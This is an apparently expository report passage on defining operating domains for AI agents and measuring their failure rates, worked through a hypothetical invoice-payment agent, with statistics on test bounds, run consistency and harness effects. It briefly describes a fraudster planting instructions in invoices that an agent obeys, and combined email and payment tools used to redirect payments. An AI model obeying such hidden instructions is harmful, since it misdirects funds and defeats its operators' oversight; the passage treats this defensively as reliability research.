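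A few such cases can change what the company ought to do. Suppose 1,000 invoices pass all the machine checks. Two clerks sort them independently and agree that 960 are ordinary, but disagree about the other 40. The agent gets 99% of the 960 right but only half of the 40. Its success rate inside its domain is therefore 99% if "ordinary" excludes the disputed invoices and about 97% if it includes them. At the costs used earlier, the company should skip checks only above 97.5%, so whether clerks should check every invoice in the domain or none depends on how "ordinary" is defined.

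Vagueness can also make the domain circular, because a manager can decide after a bad payment that the invoice wasn't ordinary. To prevent this, people who haven't seen the outcome should decide which invoices are in the domain. Publishing how often they agree would also help. Hsu and colleagues plan to test their own vocabulary in a similar way, by asking different people to classify the same example deployments and comparing the answers.

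The condition "no legal dispute" is vague, since a dispute might begin with a complaint, a lawyer's letter or a court filing. Even with a precise definition, the agent may lack the information to tell whether a dispute exists. For example, the purchasing manager might have complained by telephone about damaged goods that morning, and the supplier file would not show it.

The company could replace the condition with one that software can check, such as "the legal department has not put a hold on this supplier". Everyone can then agree on whether an invoice is inside the domain, but the boundary is slightly different. An invoice from a supplier with an unflagged dispute is now inside the written domain, although the company never meant the agent to pay it. The person who sets the hold now makes the judgement, and its quality depends on how promptly they do so. This change is usually worthwhile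 for a performance claim, because the company can test the agent on invoices without a hold and include any wrongly paid disputes in the error rate.

Letting the language model decide whether an invoice is ordinary would leave the system to judge when it has left its domain, as in SAE International's example of the faded lane lines. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes translating vague policies into checkable rules as an unsolved problem. One attempt it cites, ShieldAgent, extracted rules from policy documents with 90.1% recall, missing about one rule in ten.

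Park objects more generally that nobody can fully specify an agent in advance. A request such as "prepare for a business trip" is too incomplete to specify before someone makes it, so Park would complete the specification just before the agent acts, by adding company policies, manuals and past records. This argument is more persuasive for the details of a task than for its limits. The company can't know what invoices will arrive next month, but it can decide today that the agent will not pay more than 5,000 dollars for any of them. Park accepts a version of this distinction, since the Agentic Job Description still sets boundaries before the work begins. If the limits changed with each request, a success rate would not describe a stable domain.

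### How much detail to include

Each blurred case gives the company a reason to add another line, perhaps a list of phrases that indicate a settlement, a minimum scan resolution or a special rule for one supplier. In *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, Osborne and Hawkins warn against both too little and too much detail when describing the operating context of machines such as driverless shuttles and delivery robots. If the description is too sparse, the designers may have missed foreseeable interactions and can't be confident that the system is safe. If they have to list every object the machine could meet, the number of possible situations grows so large that they lose sight of which ones matter.

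Ten yes-or-no conditions on which invoices an agent may process produce 1,024 combinations, and 20 produce more than a million, far too many to test one by one. Extra conditions also shrink the domain. If each of 20 conditions excluded 2% of invoices independently of the others, the agent could process only about two-thirds of them, and clerks would have to process the rest. Somebody must also keep each condition up to date, because an outdated list of approved suppliers wrongly includes or excludes invoices even if the agent hasn't changed.

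Osborne and Hawkins recommend starting with a coarse description and adding detail only when a safety analysis shows a need for it. For a robot in an office, the first version might list only moving and fixed objects. Moisture, one of their examples, could matter because it makes the floor slippery or fogs a camera lens, and the designers can't tell which until they have chosen the tyres and the camera. If they write "rainfall" into the domain at the start, they might describe the wrong thing.

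For the invoice agent, the company would leave out scan resolution until someone found that the agent misreads digits on faint scans. The company would then add a minimum resolution, which software can check. This keeps the statement short, but it leaves out any hazard that the analysts fail to foresee. Osborne and Hawkins put the method forward for review and used a robot still in development as their example, so there is little evidence yet about how much it misses.

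They also build on earlier work on degraded vehicles to describe a reduced domain. When something in or around a system changes and takes it outside its full domain, it can sometimes keep operating under tighter restrictions instead of stopping. If the delivery system went down, the invoice agent could still read invoices and prepare payments for a clerk to approve, which would move it from T3 to T2. The company would have to write down and test that reduced mode too, which would make the statement longer again.

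### The domain as a set of world states

Bensalem and colleagues define the ODD mathematically as a subset, W_ODD, of W, the set of all world states the agent could reach while deployed. W_ODD contains the states in which someone has certified the system to act. They describe states along five dimensions: the physical layout, what the sensors can perceive, the context (such as the time of day), the rules on authorization, and social norms such as privacy. Because the last two are included, a robot that is able to cross a hospital corridor can still be outside its domain there if the hospital bars robots at that hour.

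The guarantee is a contract under which the system satisfies a property Γ with probability at least p if an assumption A holds. A includes the condition that the world is in W_ODD. When that condition is false, the contract isn't broken, but it guarantees nothing. The capability specification is conditional in the same way. Bensalem and colleagues add a separate guarantee that the system stays inside W_ODD and blocks any part of a plan that would leave it, so failing to notice the exit still counts against the system, as with the car on packed snow.

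Their proposed software decides whether the world is in W_ODD, and it always gives the same answer for the same information. It can't observe the true state w directly, so it works from an estimate, which they write as ŵ. In the case of the unrecorded complaint about damaged goods, the estimate contains no dispute, so the software answers "inside" even though the true state is outside. When records are incomplete, the software can make the same mistake every time, so a precise definition of the domain doesn't guarantee that anyone can tell whether a case falls inside it.

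Under the strict contract, an invoice for 5,001 dollars also voids the guarantee just as completely as one for five million. Bensalem and colleagues would like a more gradual version, in which a small violation of the assumption weakens the guarantee proportionately. This requires measuring distance from the boundary, which is easy for amounts of money. They acknowledge that no suitable measure exists for meanings, and it isn't clear what it would be for an invoice to be slightly outside "ordinary". A gradual guarantee is therefore harder to define for judgement conditions than for machine-checkable ones.

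Being inside the domain is also only one of three things that have to go right in their scheme. The plan must follow the user's intent and the applicable policies, the world must be in W_ODD, and the system must carry out the plan safely. The overall probability is

Pr(safe) = p_U × p_O|U × p_F|OU,

where each factor is the probability that one requirement holds, given that the ones before it do. With 99% for each, the product is about 97%.

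They concede that this concerns safety, not usefulness, since a system that blocked every action would pass. A capability specification has a similar loophole. The company can raise p by excluding difficult invoices until only a handful of trivial ones remain in the domain. Readers of the claim should therefore ask both what share of real invoices falls inside the domain and how many of those the agent gets right.

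### Who has to write it

The schemes from Hsu and colleagues and the World Economic Forum are voluntary. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring a domain statement. It defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions. The provider is the firm that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, the provider must supply instructions that cover the expected accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect it. The organization using the system must follow those instructions. These requirements combine a stated domain with a stated level of performance, much as a capability specification does.

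These duties are not yet in force, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, July 2026). They would probably not apply to the invoice agent anyway, because the high-risk uses are things like hiring and credit scoring. Hsu and colleagues also object that the Act requires human oversight without defining a scale of autonomy, and that it leaves the reliability of the deployed system unmeasured.

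In April 2026, the US federal banking agencies issued SR 26-2, guidance on how banks should manage the risks of the models they use. According to Hsu and colleagues, it excludes generative and agentic AI from model risk management and directs banks to their broader risk practices. They think this gives banks more flexibility but leaves them without clear supervisory expectations. They offer their own Profile to fill this gap, so they have an interest in saying it exists, though Hsu also knows the subject as a former acting head of one of those agencies.

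A provider couldn't write the whole statement for the invoice agent alone. It may know which model versions it tested and where the model tends to fail, but it doesn't know which suppliers the company has approved, what the agent's bank credentials allow, or whether a clerk is on duty. The World Economic Forum therefore divides the work so that developers document the agent's capabilities and known limitations, the organization installing it defines its role and authority, and risk and compliance staff approve the result. The people who work with the invoices would have to help with the judgement conditions, because they know what an ordinary request looks like.

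## Measuring capability inside a bounded domain

Once the company has written down its agent's domain, it can test the agent on invoices from that domain. It needs a failure rate f (one minus the success rate p) that will still hold for next month's invoices. The measured rate depends on which invoices the company uses, whether it tests the agent as installed, who judges the payments, and how many tests it runs.

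### Testing to find faults and testing to measure them

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) compares testing to find faults with driving practice, and testing to estimate reliability with a driving exam. During practice, the instructor makes the learner repeat the hardest manoeuvres. During the exam, the examiner follows a set route meant to resemble everyday driving. Engineers looking for faults in software likewise choose difficult or suspicious cases, so the failure rate on those cases is not the failure rate in use.

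The number of faults is a poor guide too. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure only roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred of them would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years. A folder of trick invoices, with upside-down scans and misleading totals, would therefore help the company improve its agent but wouldn't give it a value for f.

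To measure f, the company has to draw test cases in the proportions in which they occur in use. Software engineers call this distribution of cases and conditions the operational profile. If π_k is the share of cases of kind k, and f_k is the failure rate on that kind, then

f = π₁f₁ + π₂f₂ + … + π_K f_K.

Suppose the agent fails on 0.5% of short invoices and 3% of long ones. At a company where 80% of invoices are short, f is 1%. At another where only 20% are short, f is 2.5%, and leaving payments unchecked no longer saves money at the costs used earlier. Both companies could have the same agent and the same written domain. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly notes that a vendor may want to know a model's reliability across all subjects, while a Python developer cares only about Python.

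The simplest method is to draw a random sample of recent invoices that meet the domain's conditions. To learn more about long invoices, the company can also include more of them than a random sample would, as long as it weights the results to match their real share.

A short usage log leaves the shares themselves uncertain. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, put the expected share of a kind of case between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where m of the M logged cases are of that kind and s is the weight of the assessor's starting assumptions. With s = 2, finding 10 long invoices among 50 gives a range of 19% to 23%, and finding 200 among 1,000 narrows it to almost exactly 20%. (The range reflects only the starting assumptions, so ordinary sampling error comes on top.)

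For agents, past cases can be a misleading guide to future ones. Suppliers sent last year's invoices to clerks. Once an agent pays the invoices, a fraudster who finds that it obeys instructions hidden in them will send more of that kind, however rare they were in the log. An f measured from ordinary invoices covers only ordinary use, so Zhao treats security as a separate claim that needs its own threat analysis.

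### The agent as installed, and someone to judge it

Test environments often leave out part of the deployment. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents order tests and medicines through a hospital record system. When an agent sends an order, the benchmark checks only that it can read the format, then reports success without passing the order to the record server. Some agents sent orders to an address that the server would have rejected, but still received a success message. A dummy bank that accepts every transfer could hide the same flaw in the invoice agent.

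The company could instead let the agent prepare payments for live invoices while clerks make the actual payments. This tests the agent on real cases in the proportions in which they occur, but it doesn't test whether the agent sends and records a payment correctly.

Test grading can also be wrong because answer keys contain mistakes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Measured accuracy was significantly higher on the remaining tasks because agents no longer lost marks for correct work.

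A judge who misses failures makes f look too low. If the judge catches a fraction d of them, the company has to divide its measured bound by d. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers caught 39% of silent defects. At that rate, a measured bound of 1% becomes a real bound of just above 2.5%, and the company would have to keep checking every payment.

### From test results to an upper bound

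Suppose the agent pays n test invoices without a failure. If the tests are independent and the true failure rate is f, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which this probability falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly

3/n.

If an agent completes 299 independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is just under 1%. An agent that failed 1% of the time would have slightly less than a 5% chance of passing all 299.

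*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this reasoning to tests for harmful outputs. Claiming that a model produces them less than 0.1% of the time requires about 3,000 tests with no harmful output. A model that produces one in every 1,000 tries has a 73% chance of producing none on StrongREJECT, a test set of 313 prompts. For agents, *ANI-Gamut* (2026) plans a few hundred runs for each combination of conditions under which it would claim that damage occurs less than 1% of the time. The number of runs needed therefore grows with each part of the domain that gets its own claimed rate.

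The invoice company only needs to show that f is below 2.5%, and 119 tests without a failure are enough to do that. But an agent whose true failure rate is 1% has only a 30% chance of passing all 119. A longer test that allows some failures is more useful. Ten failures in 1,000 tests give an average of 1% and an upper bound of about 1.7%, so the company can stop checking. One failure in 100 tests gives the same average but an upper bound of about 4.7%, which is too high for the company to stop checking.

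The company should also allow for inconclusive test results. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents, has three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. In its example, the required pass rate is 85%, but after 50 trials the lower bound on the agent's pass rate is 78.9%. The verdict is inconclusive because the agent may well meet the requirement, but 50 trials aren't enough to establish that it does.

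An agent with a low failure rate may still fail in ways nobody has seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes an upper bound on the probability that the next case fails in a new way, and the bound remains valid no matter when the tester stops. The Good–Turing estimate, an older rule of thumb, illustrates the idea. If three kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in 1,000 tests, the chance that the next test reveals a new kind is about 0.3%. Both the bound and the estimate depend on how finely the tester sorts failures into kinds. If "wrong payee" is one kind and has already occurred, the first payment to a fraudster won't count as new.

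### When 300 runs are not 300 tests

The 3/n rule requires independent tests, and runs of an agent often aren't independent. Tunctürk and colleagues tested three agents, each built on a different model, on reading official hazard statements from saved web pages about nine chemicals. Each agent read each page ten times, and 267 of the 270 calls were usable. They put the effective sample size between 9 and 267. One agent failed on 7 of its 69 runs in the harder group of chemicals, but all seven failures came from one chemical. Testing that chemical again would have added failures without showing how the agent does on others.

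A standard formula from survey statistics gives the size of the effect. If a tester runs each of c cases r times, the effective number of tests is

cr / (1 + (r − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same case. Suppose the company runs 60 invoices five times each, with no failures. If ρ is 0, it has 300 tests and a bound of 1%. If ρ is 0.5, it has the equivalent of 100 tests and a bound of 3%. If ρ is 1, it has 60 tests and a bound of about 5%. A clean record gives it no way to estimate ρ, because it contains no failures that could cluster. Different invoices can be correlated too, for example when they all use the same supplier's template.

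Running 300 different invoices once each is therefore a better way to estimate f, but repeated runs are useful for finding where the failures are. One agent might always fail on the same 10 of 100 invoices, while another fails on each of the 100 invoices one time in ten. Both have an f of 10%. If the company can work out what the 10 bad invoices have in common, it can exclude them from the first agent's domain and bring f close to zero. No boundary would help with the second agent, although running it twice and comparing the results might.

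### How consistent agents are

Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with a consistency score. For each task they calculate the share p̂ of runs that succeed, then average (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks. The agent that always fails on the same invoices scores 1, because every task has a p̂ of either 0 or 1. The agent that fails one time in ten on everything scores 0.64, given enough runs. The score means little without the success rate, because always failing a task scores as high as always succeeding.

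Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and file handling, and the 26 tasks from τ-bench, five times each. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output where they could, so much of the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. Consistency was still low for every model. Over the two years, a broader reliability score that includes consistency rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose on both. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways of approaching a task.

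The researchers also had GPT-4o reword every task in five ways. Some models lost much more accuracy than others when the wording changed, although most coped well with tool failures that were introduced deliberately. The invoice agent's instructions stay the same, but suppliers phrase similar requests differently, so the company should test the agent on invoices from many suppliers.

Two benchmarks, each run with one harness, are a narrow basis for a general conclusion, but newer models also vary between runs. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents have to reconstruct electronic circuits by experimenting on their pins. GPT-6 Astra passed 5 of the 18 tasks in both runs, or 7 when it had guidance about the circuit's function. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 6 in both runs, with or without guidance. These numbers are low partly because the tasks are hard, so the gap between the two runs' scores is better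 evidence of inconsistency. Without guidance, that gap averaged about 15 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 16 for Claude Opus 5.5.

How an agent's results vary between runs matters as much as how often they vary. *ARIA* (2026) describes an agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that tests car entertainment systems. The agent ran six scenarios five times each, and 25 of the 30 runs agreed with the most common result for their scenario. Most of the other five stopped with an error before reaching a verdict. An invoice agent that varied in this way would be inconvenient but fairly safe, because a clerk could process the invoices it abandoned.

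Bellibatlu and colleagues found a more worrying kind of variation, in which an agent's orders differed between runs even when the benchmark's verdict stayed the same. They ran 50 hospital tasks five times with each of two models at each of two levels of randomness, 1,000 runs in all. With the larger model at the higher setting, the agent placed an order at least once on 43 of the tasks, and on all 43 its orders differed between runs. On 26 it ordered something in some runs and nothing in others. On 28 it changed a code, a recorded value, a dose or the substance to be measured between runs. On 22 of the 43 tasks, the benchmark recorded a fail every time. The models were small and compressed, and Bellibatlu and colleagues don't claim that these rates apply to other models. Their study does show why the company should count different failures separately, since a phone call can resolve an unpaid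 invoice but a payment to the wrong account can lose the whole amount.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how consistently agents chose tools and the arguments they passed to them, using six older models and 19 office tasks, with ten runs of each. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents scored 0.87 for choosing the same tools in the same order and 0.69 for using the same arguments. The score for arguments fell to 0.52 when requests were ambiguous. Agents that kept to the same sequence of tools were right 90% of the time, compared with 61% for the rest, but variation in arguments made no clear difference to accuracy. The finding about arguments probably doesn't extend to payments, because many of the arguments in the study were things like search queries, which can be worded in several ways, whereas a payment has one correct amount and one correct account.

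### From steps to whole tasks

Paying an invoice takes many steps. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 20 succeed with probability

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%.

To reach 99% for the whole task, each step would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time.

An agent's steps are not independent, since each choice depends on earlier results. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, warn that errors can accumulate as an agent repeats its loop. But dependence does not necessarily reduce the share of runs without errors. If the agent misreads the order number at step 2, many later steps fail in the same run, which, for a fixed failure rate per step, leaves more of the other runs free of errors. If each of 20 steps fails in 1% of runs, between 80% and 99% of runs have no failed step, so the 82% expected from independent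 steps is close to the worst case. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes will do better.

The 99% figure for each step is usually the weak point, because testing each step separately on a short, clean input may give a better figure than the agent achieves at step 18 of a long task. The company should therefore test whole invoices, from arrival to recorded payment, and use the step calculation only to find the step that most needs improvement.

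The same arithmetic applies to a run of cases. With an f of 1%, the chance of paying 100 invoices without an error is 37%, if errors are independent. In practice errors tend to come in batches, as when a supplier changes its template. For the same f, this means that more runs are error-free, but those with errors have more of them.

### Cases from outside the tested domain

So far f describes only cases inside the domain. Suppose a share e of the cases the agent handles lies outside it, and nobody knows how the agent performs on them. In the worst case it fails on all of them, so the weighted sum gives

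overall failure rate ≤ (1 − e)f + e.

With f at 1% and e at 5%, the bound is 5.95%. Even if the agent never failed inside the domain, the bound would still be 5%. To keep the bound under 2.5% with f at 1%, the company would have to keep e below about 1.5%.

This bound is an upper limit, and the actual failure rate will probably be lower because the agent will probably get many of the outside cases right. To know e, the company needs someone to sort real cases by domain. In the earlier example, two clerks disagreed about whether 40 of 1,000 invoices were ordinary. If all 40 count as outside, e is 4% and the bound is about 5%. If f and e are each 95% upper bounds, the company can claim only 90% confidence that both hold. The formula also counts all failures equally, although accepting a settlement by mistake could cost far more than the 200 dollars assumed for an ordinary error.

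### Why the claim expires

All this evidence is about one deployment at one time. A new model version can change f on every kind of invoice. A new tool gives the agent new ways to fail, and wider credentials make failures more harmful. Sometimes the company can't tell that something has changed. Tunctürk and colleagues called two of their models by general names instead of dated versions, so the supplier could have replaced either model under the same name.

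The mix of cases can change while the deployment stays the same. If long invoices grew from 20% to 50% of the total, f would rise from 1% to 1.75% without any change to the agent. Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary of work by Rabanser and colleagues, recommends regular re-testing to catch this kind of silent decline.

If the company handles 1,000 invoices a month and judging a test costs 5 dollars, the same as a check, re-testing with 299 tests costs 1,495 dollars, more than half of the 2,700 dollars the company saved by checking only unusual invoices. It could spread the cost by checking a small random sample of live payments and counting each check as a test. Zhao notes that engineers have methods for carrying evidence over from one version of a program to the next, but nobody has yet established how much of that evidence still applies when the language model changes.

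### Floors, evidence levels and expiry dates

The Agent Reliability Profile turns these ideas into rules. It records an agent's scope, test results, evidence and the conditions under which the claim lapses.

Some results are pass-or-fail floors that good performance elsewhere can't offset. In one of Hsu and colleagues' examples, a coding agent must not attempt a catastrophic action during testing and must recognize the edge of its domain at or above a set rate. An agent that sorts financial-crime alerts fails if it invents any fact in a draft report. If that agent fails a floor, the bank can't issue the Profile, however high the agent's average score.

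A floor of zero failures needs a stated number of runs. By the 3/n rule, an agent that attempts no catastrophic action in 50 runs could still attempt one in almost 6% of cases. Without a fixed number, banks could also pass more easily by testing less. An agent that attempts a catastrophic action once in 1,000 runs has about a 26% chance of failing a test of 299 runs, but only a 5% chance of failing one of 50. Hsu and colleagues want the test plan to specify the number of runs, but they list how many are enough as an open research question.

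The Profile has three levels of evidence:

| Level | What happens | What the bank can claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Asserted | The bank compiles its own documents and settings, and runs no tests | What it believes it has installed |
| 2, Validated | The bank tests the agent in its own environment | No critical control failed under the tested conditions |
| 3, Verified | A qualified independent assessor runs the tests | The same, on the word of someone outside the bank |

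Each part of the scope gets its own level, and the Profile's headline level is the lowest of them, so that strong evidence about one part can't obscure a gap in another. If an independent assessor has tested the agent's permitted actions but the bank has only described its safeguards, the whole Profile is Level 1. The levels rank evidence by who ran the tests, so a reader also needs to know the number of runs. A Level 3 Profile based on 30 runs could support a much weaker bound than a Level 2 Profile based on 3,000. Level 1 evidence can't support a capability specification because it includes no tests from which to estimate p.

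A separate label shows that an assessor has tested the agent on hidden scenarios in a shared environment, so that readers can compare it with agents at other banks. Hsu and colleagues say this label adds no assurance about the agent's behaviour in its own bank.

Every Profile has a validity window and an invalidation list. In both fully worked examples, the window lasts one month or until a material change, whichever comes first. The list separates changes that void the Profile from those that require partial re-testing and those that are cosmetic. Changes that would normally void it include a new domain, a more consequential class of action, the removal of a critical safeguard, and a change of model or harness that could alter the tested behaviour. In another example, when a supplier releases a new model for a bank's payment-exceptions agent, the bank suspends the Profile until it has repeated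 the tests, and its governance committee sees the suspension the same day. Hsu and colleagues don't yet know which changes need a full re-test. Drift in the cases is harder to list because it happens without anyone deciding to change anything.

The Profile is still a proposal, and Hsu and colleagues report no trial of it. They would first test their vocabulary. Banks would then produce Level 1 Profiles for real agents, and test those agents afterwards. MLCommons, the non-profit consortium behind the Profile, told the Financial Stability Board in its *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026) that several banks have joined the working group. MLCommons (2025) has also published a prototype "maturity ladder", which rates agent products against reliability thresholds. Hsu and colleagues would accept such a rating as evidence in a Profile, but would still require a test of the agent that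 a bank has installed.

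## Why general-purpose agents resist a capability specification

The invoice agent's capability is relatively easy to measure because the company chose one task in advance, fixed the list of tools, and can check whether a payment was right. But many companies install general-purpose agents, which attempt whatever a user asks. Suppose the accounts staff start asking the invoice agent to draft letters to suppliers, forecast next quarter's costs and plan a trip to a trade fair. Its success rate on invoices is a poor guide to how well it will do any of these tasks, and the company has not tested it on them.

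### The tasks come after the tests

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a preprint about policing, explains why narrow AI was easier to measure. To build a face-matching system, engineers had to define the task, collect examples with the right answers and train the system to reduce its errors, which also gave them an error rate. With a general-purpose model, a user can skip this work and start a new application by writing a prompt, and may do so long after the last test.

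The tester therefore doesn't know which kinds of case will arise or in what shares, and needs both to calculate f. Often there is no agreed standard of success either. A cost forecast, for example, can contain only true statements and still mislead managers by what it leaves out. Relins and Birks conclude that accuracy can't be quantified over unbounded outputs, and recommend that police forces pause operational use of general-purpose AI until adequate evidence exists. Their argument is strongest for free-text judgements. Once someone names a checkable task, such as paying an invoice, testers can agree on what counts as success even if the model can do many other things.

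Usage logs can give a rough picture of what people ask of an agent whose tasks nobody restricted. For *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) started with about 10.5 million requests that users of personal AI assistants had agreed to share. They grouped similar requests, kept the 233 coherent groups among the 250 largest, and had developers build 100 test tasks from descriptions of those groups. The resulting picture covers only past requests from one set of users, and it excludes requests too unusual to belong to a large group.

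### Wording has no units

If a car drives well in 2 millimetres of rain per hour and in 10, engineers have some reason to expect it to drive well in 5. Sentences have no comparable scale. Nobody can measure the difference between "please settle by the 30th" and "kindly arrange payment before month end" in a way that reliably predicts whether an agent will treat them alike.

Rewording a prompt can greatly change an agent's behaviour. In one simulated public service in *Read and Ignore* (2026), an agent replied that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt, but in 0% and 100% of runs with two rewordings that had the same meaning. The experiments included small, older models such as Llama-3.1-8B, so the effect may be weaker in current models. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) points out that a misread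 instruction can do more damage in an agent than in a system that answers a single question, because the mistake affects later actions.

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) tried to give language something like a scale. She altered 100 maths problems in seven ways, including paraphrase, typing noise, irrelevant context and conflicting instructions, at several levels of severity, and ran the resulting 4,473 tests on four models. The level at which a model failed depended on the kind of change, so no single severity limit could work like a speed limit. The method would also be hard to apply to incoming work, because it measures changes to a known problem, and a supplier's invoice arrives with no original to compare it with.

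The invoice company avoids some of this difficulty by defining its domain with amounts, currencies and record numbers wherever it can. This isn't possible when the instruction is free text, such as "plan a trip to the trade fair".

### Tools that meet only at run time

Park describes how an agent can choose its tools while it works, for example through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to software. The number of possible tool combinations can be very large. Hsu and colleagues report that the payments company Stripe connects a single agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools, and lets its teams create and modify agents continuously. A thousand tools form 499,500 pairs, without counting the order of the calls or their arguments.

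Tools that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Suppose an agent can read email, edit the supplier file and pay invoices. Each tool might pass its own tests, but together they would let a fraudster use an email to change the account that receives the next payment. Splitting the work among several agents doesn't remove the problem. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, one agent retrieves data, a second constructs a transaction and a third submits it, so together they can do something that none of them can do alone.

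A company can limit this problem by giving the agent a short, fixed list of tools, as the invoice company did, but this makes the agent less general. The company also has to know what the agent can reach. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that institutions with a mixture of old systems may find it hard to produce such a list, and they would scrutinize those deployments closely whatever level of autonomy the institution claims.

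### Uneven skill on similar tasks

Testers can't run every case, so they have to assume that an agent will do about as well on an untested case as on a similar one they tested. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It describes AI systems as highly competent in some areas and highly error-prone in others, so a system with good average performance can still be unreliable on particular tasks. It cites a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made them worse at others that appeared similar.

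A more recent example is a ShellBench task in which agents had to choose a restaurant that every guest could reach, afford and eat at, and name the files that supported the choice. The evidence was deliberately confusing, since an old listing showed one venue as open while an email confirmed it was closed for a private event. Across all models and harnesses, agents chose the right venue in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts met every criterion. Another 331 failed only because they didn't name all the required files. A user who had seen the agents resolve the conflicting records would probably not expect them to fail at listing their sources.

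Training may explain some of the unevenness. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that agents are strongest in software engineering, where developers get a clear training signal because programs can check the output and errors surface quickly. Agents struggle more in fields such as law, where a qualified person has to judge the work.

Another possible cause is uneven skill at an intermediate step. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes a network trained on a task that required calculating five intermediate sums. The network learned the sums unevenly, which explained part of its failures on the final task. The task was artificial, so the result shows only how such failures could arise. If the invoice agent has a similar weakness, it might handle most split deliveries correctly but fail on those that need a particular kind of addition. The company couldn't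 exclude those invoices by appearance, because they would look like the rest to a clerk.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, illustrates how much the harness can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on another. (The score reflects how efficiently the model plays compared with people, so 62.7% is not the share of games it won.) These two figures also come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works on a problem before acting. The gap remains when the effort is the same:

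| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness and the Provider Adapter differ mainly in what the model retains between moves. With the Standard harness, the model retains only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction, which summarizes long conversations so the model can continue from them.

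OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the mechanism two months earlier for another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history became too long. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in showing that a harness understated its model's ability, but ARC Prize's own results for GPT-6 Astra support the general point.

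On everyday work, the average effect of the harness is much smaller. Koc and colleagues tested 12 models in five harnesses, and the harnesses' average scores ranged only from 42.9% to 45.2%. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) likewise found that, across benchmarks, the spread between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the spread between harnesses. But the harness can still make a large difference for a particular model. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3% in a harness called Pi and 55.4% in Claude Code. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 61.0% and 63.0% in the same two harnesses, so which model is better depends on the harness. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a set of programming tasks with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code.

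Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how well rankings hold up when the test conditions change, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of fixed pairs of model and harness scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of models alone scored between 0.15 and 0.84, depending on the benchmark, and even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise these scores by at most about 0.10. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking can't exceed

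V / (V + W/h),

where V is the variance between models, W is the variance that comes from some models suiting some harnesses better, and h is the number of harnesses in the test. If W is half of V and the test uses two harnesses, the ceiling is 0.8. Extra tasks average out lucky and unlucky tasks, but they can't remove an advantage that a harness gives to one model.

This obstacle to a capability specification is easier to overcome than the others. The company can test the agent as installed, but it can't rely on the same model's score from a different harness.

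### Counting the combinations

Even with a fixed task, harness and set of tools, ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether an invoice is scanned or typed, make 1,024 combinations. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate for a combination is at most 1%, the company needs 299 tests of that combination without a failure, or 306,176 tests for all of them. At 5 dollars a test, that would cost about 1.5 million dollars. At 1,000 invoices a month, it would take more than 25 years to receive that many real invoices.

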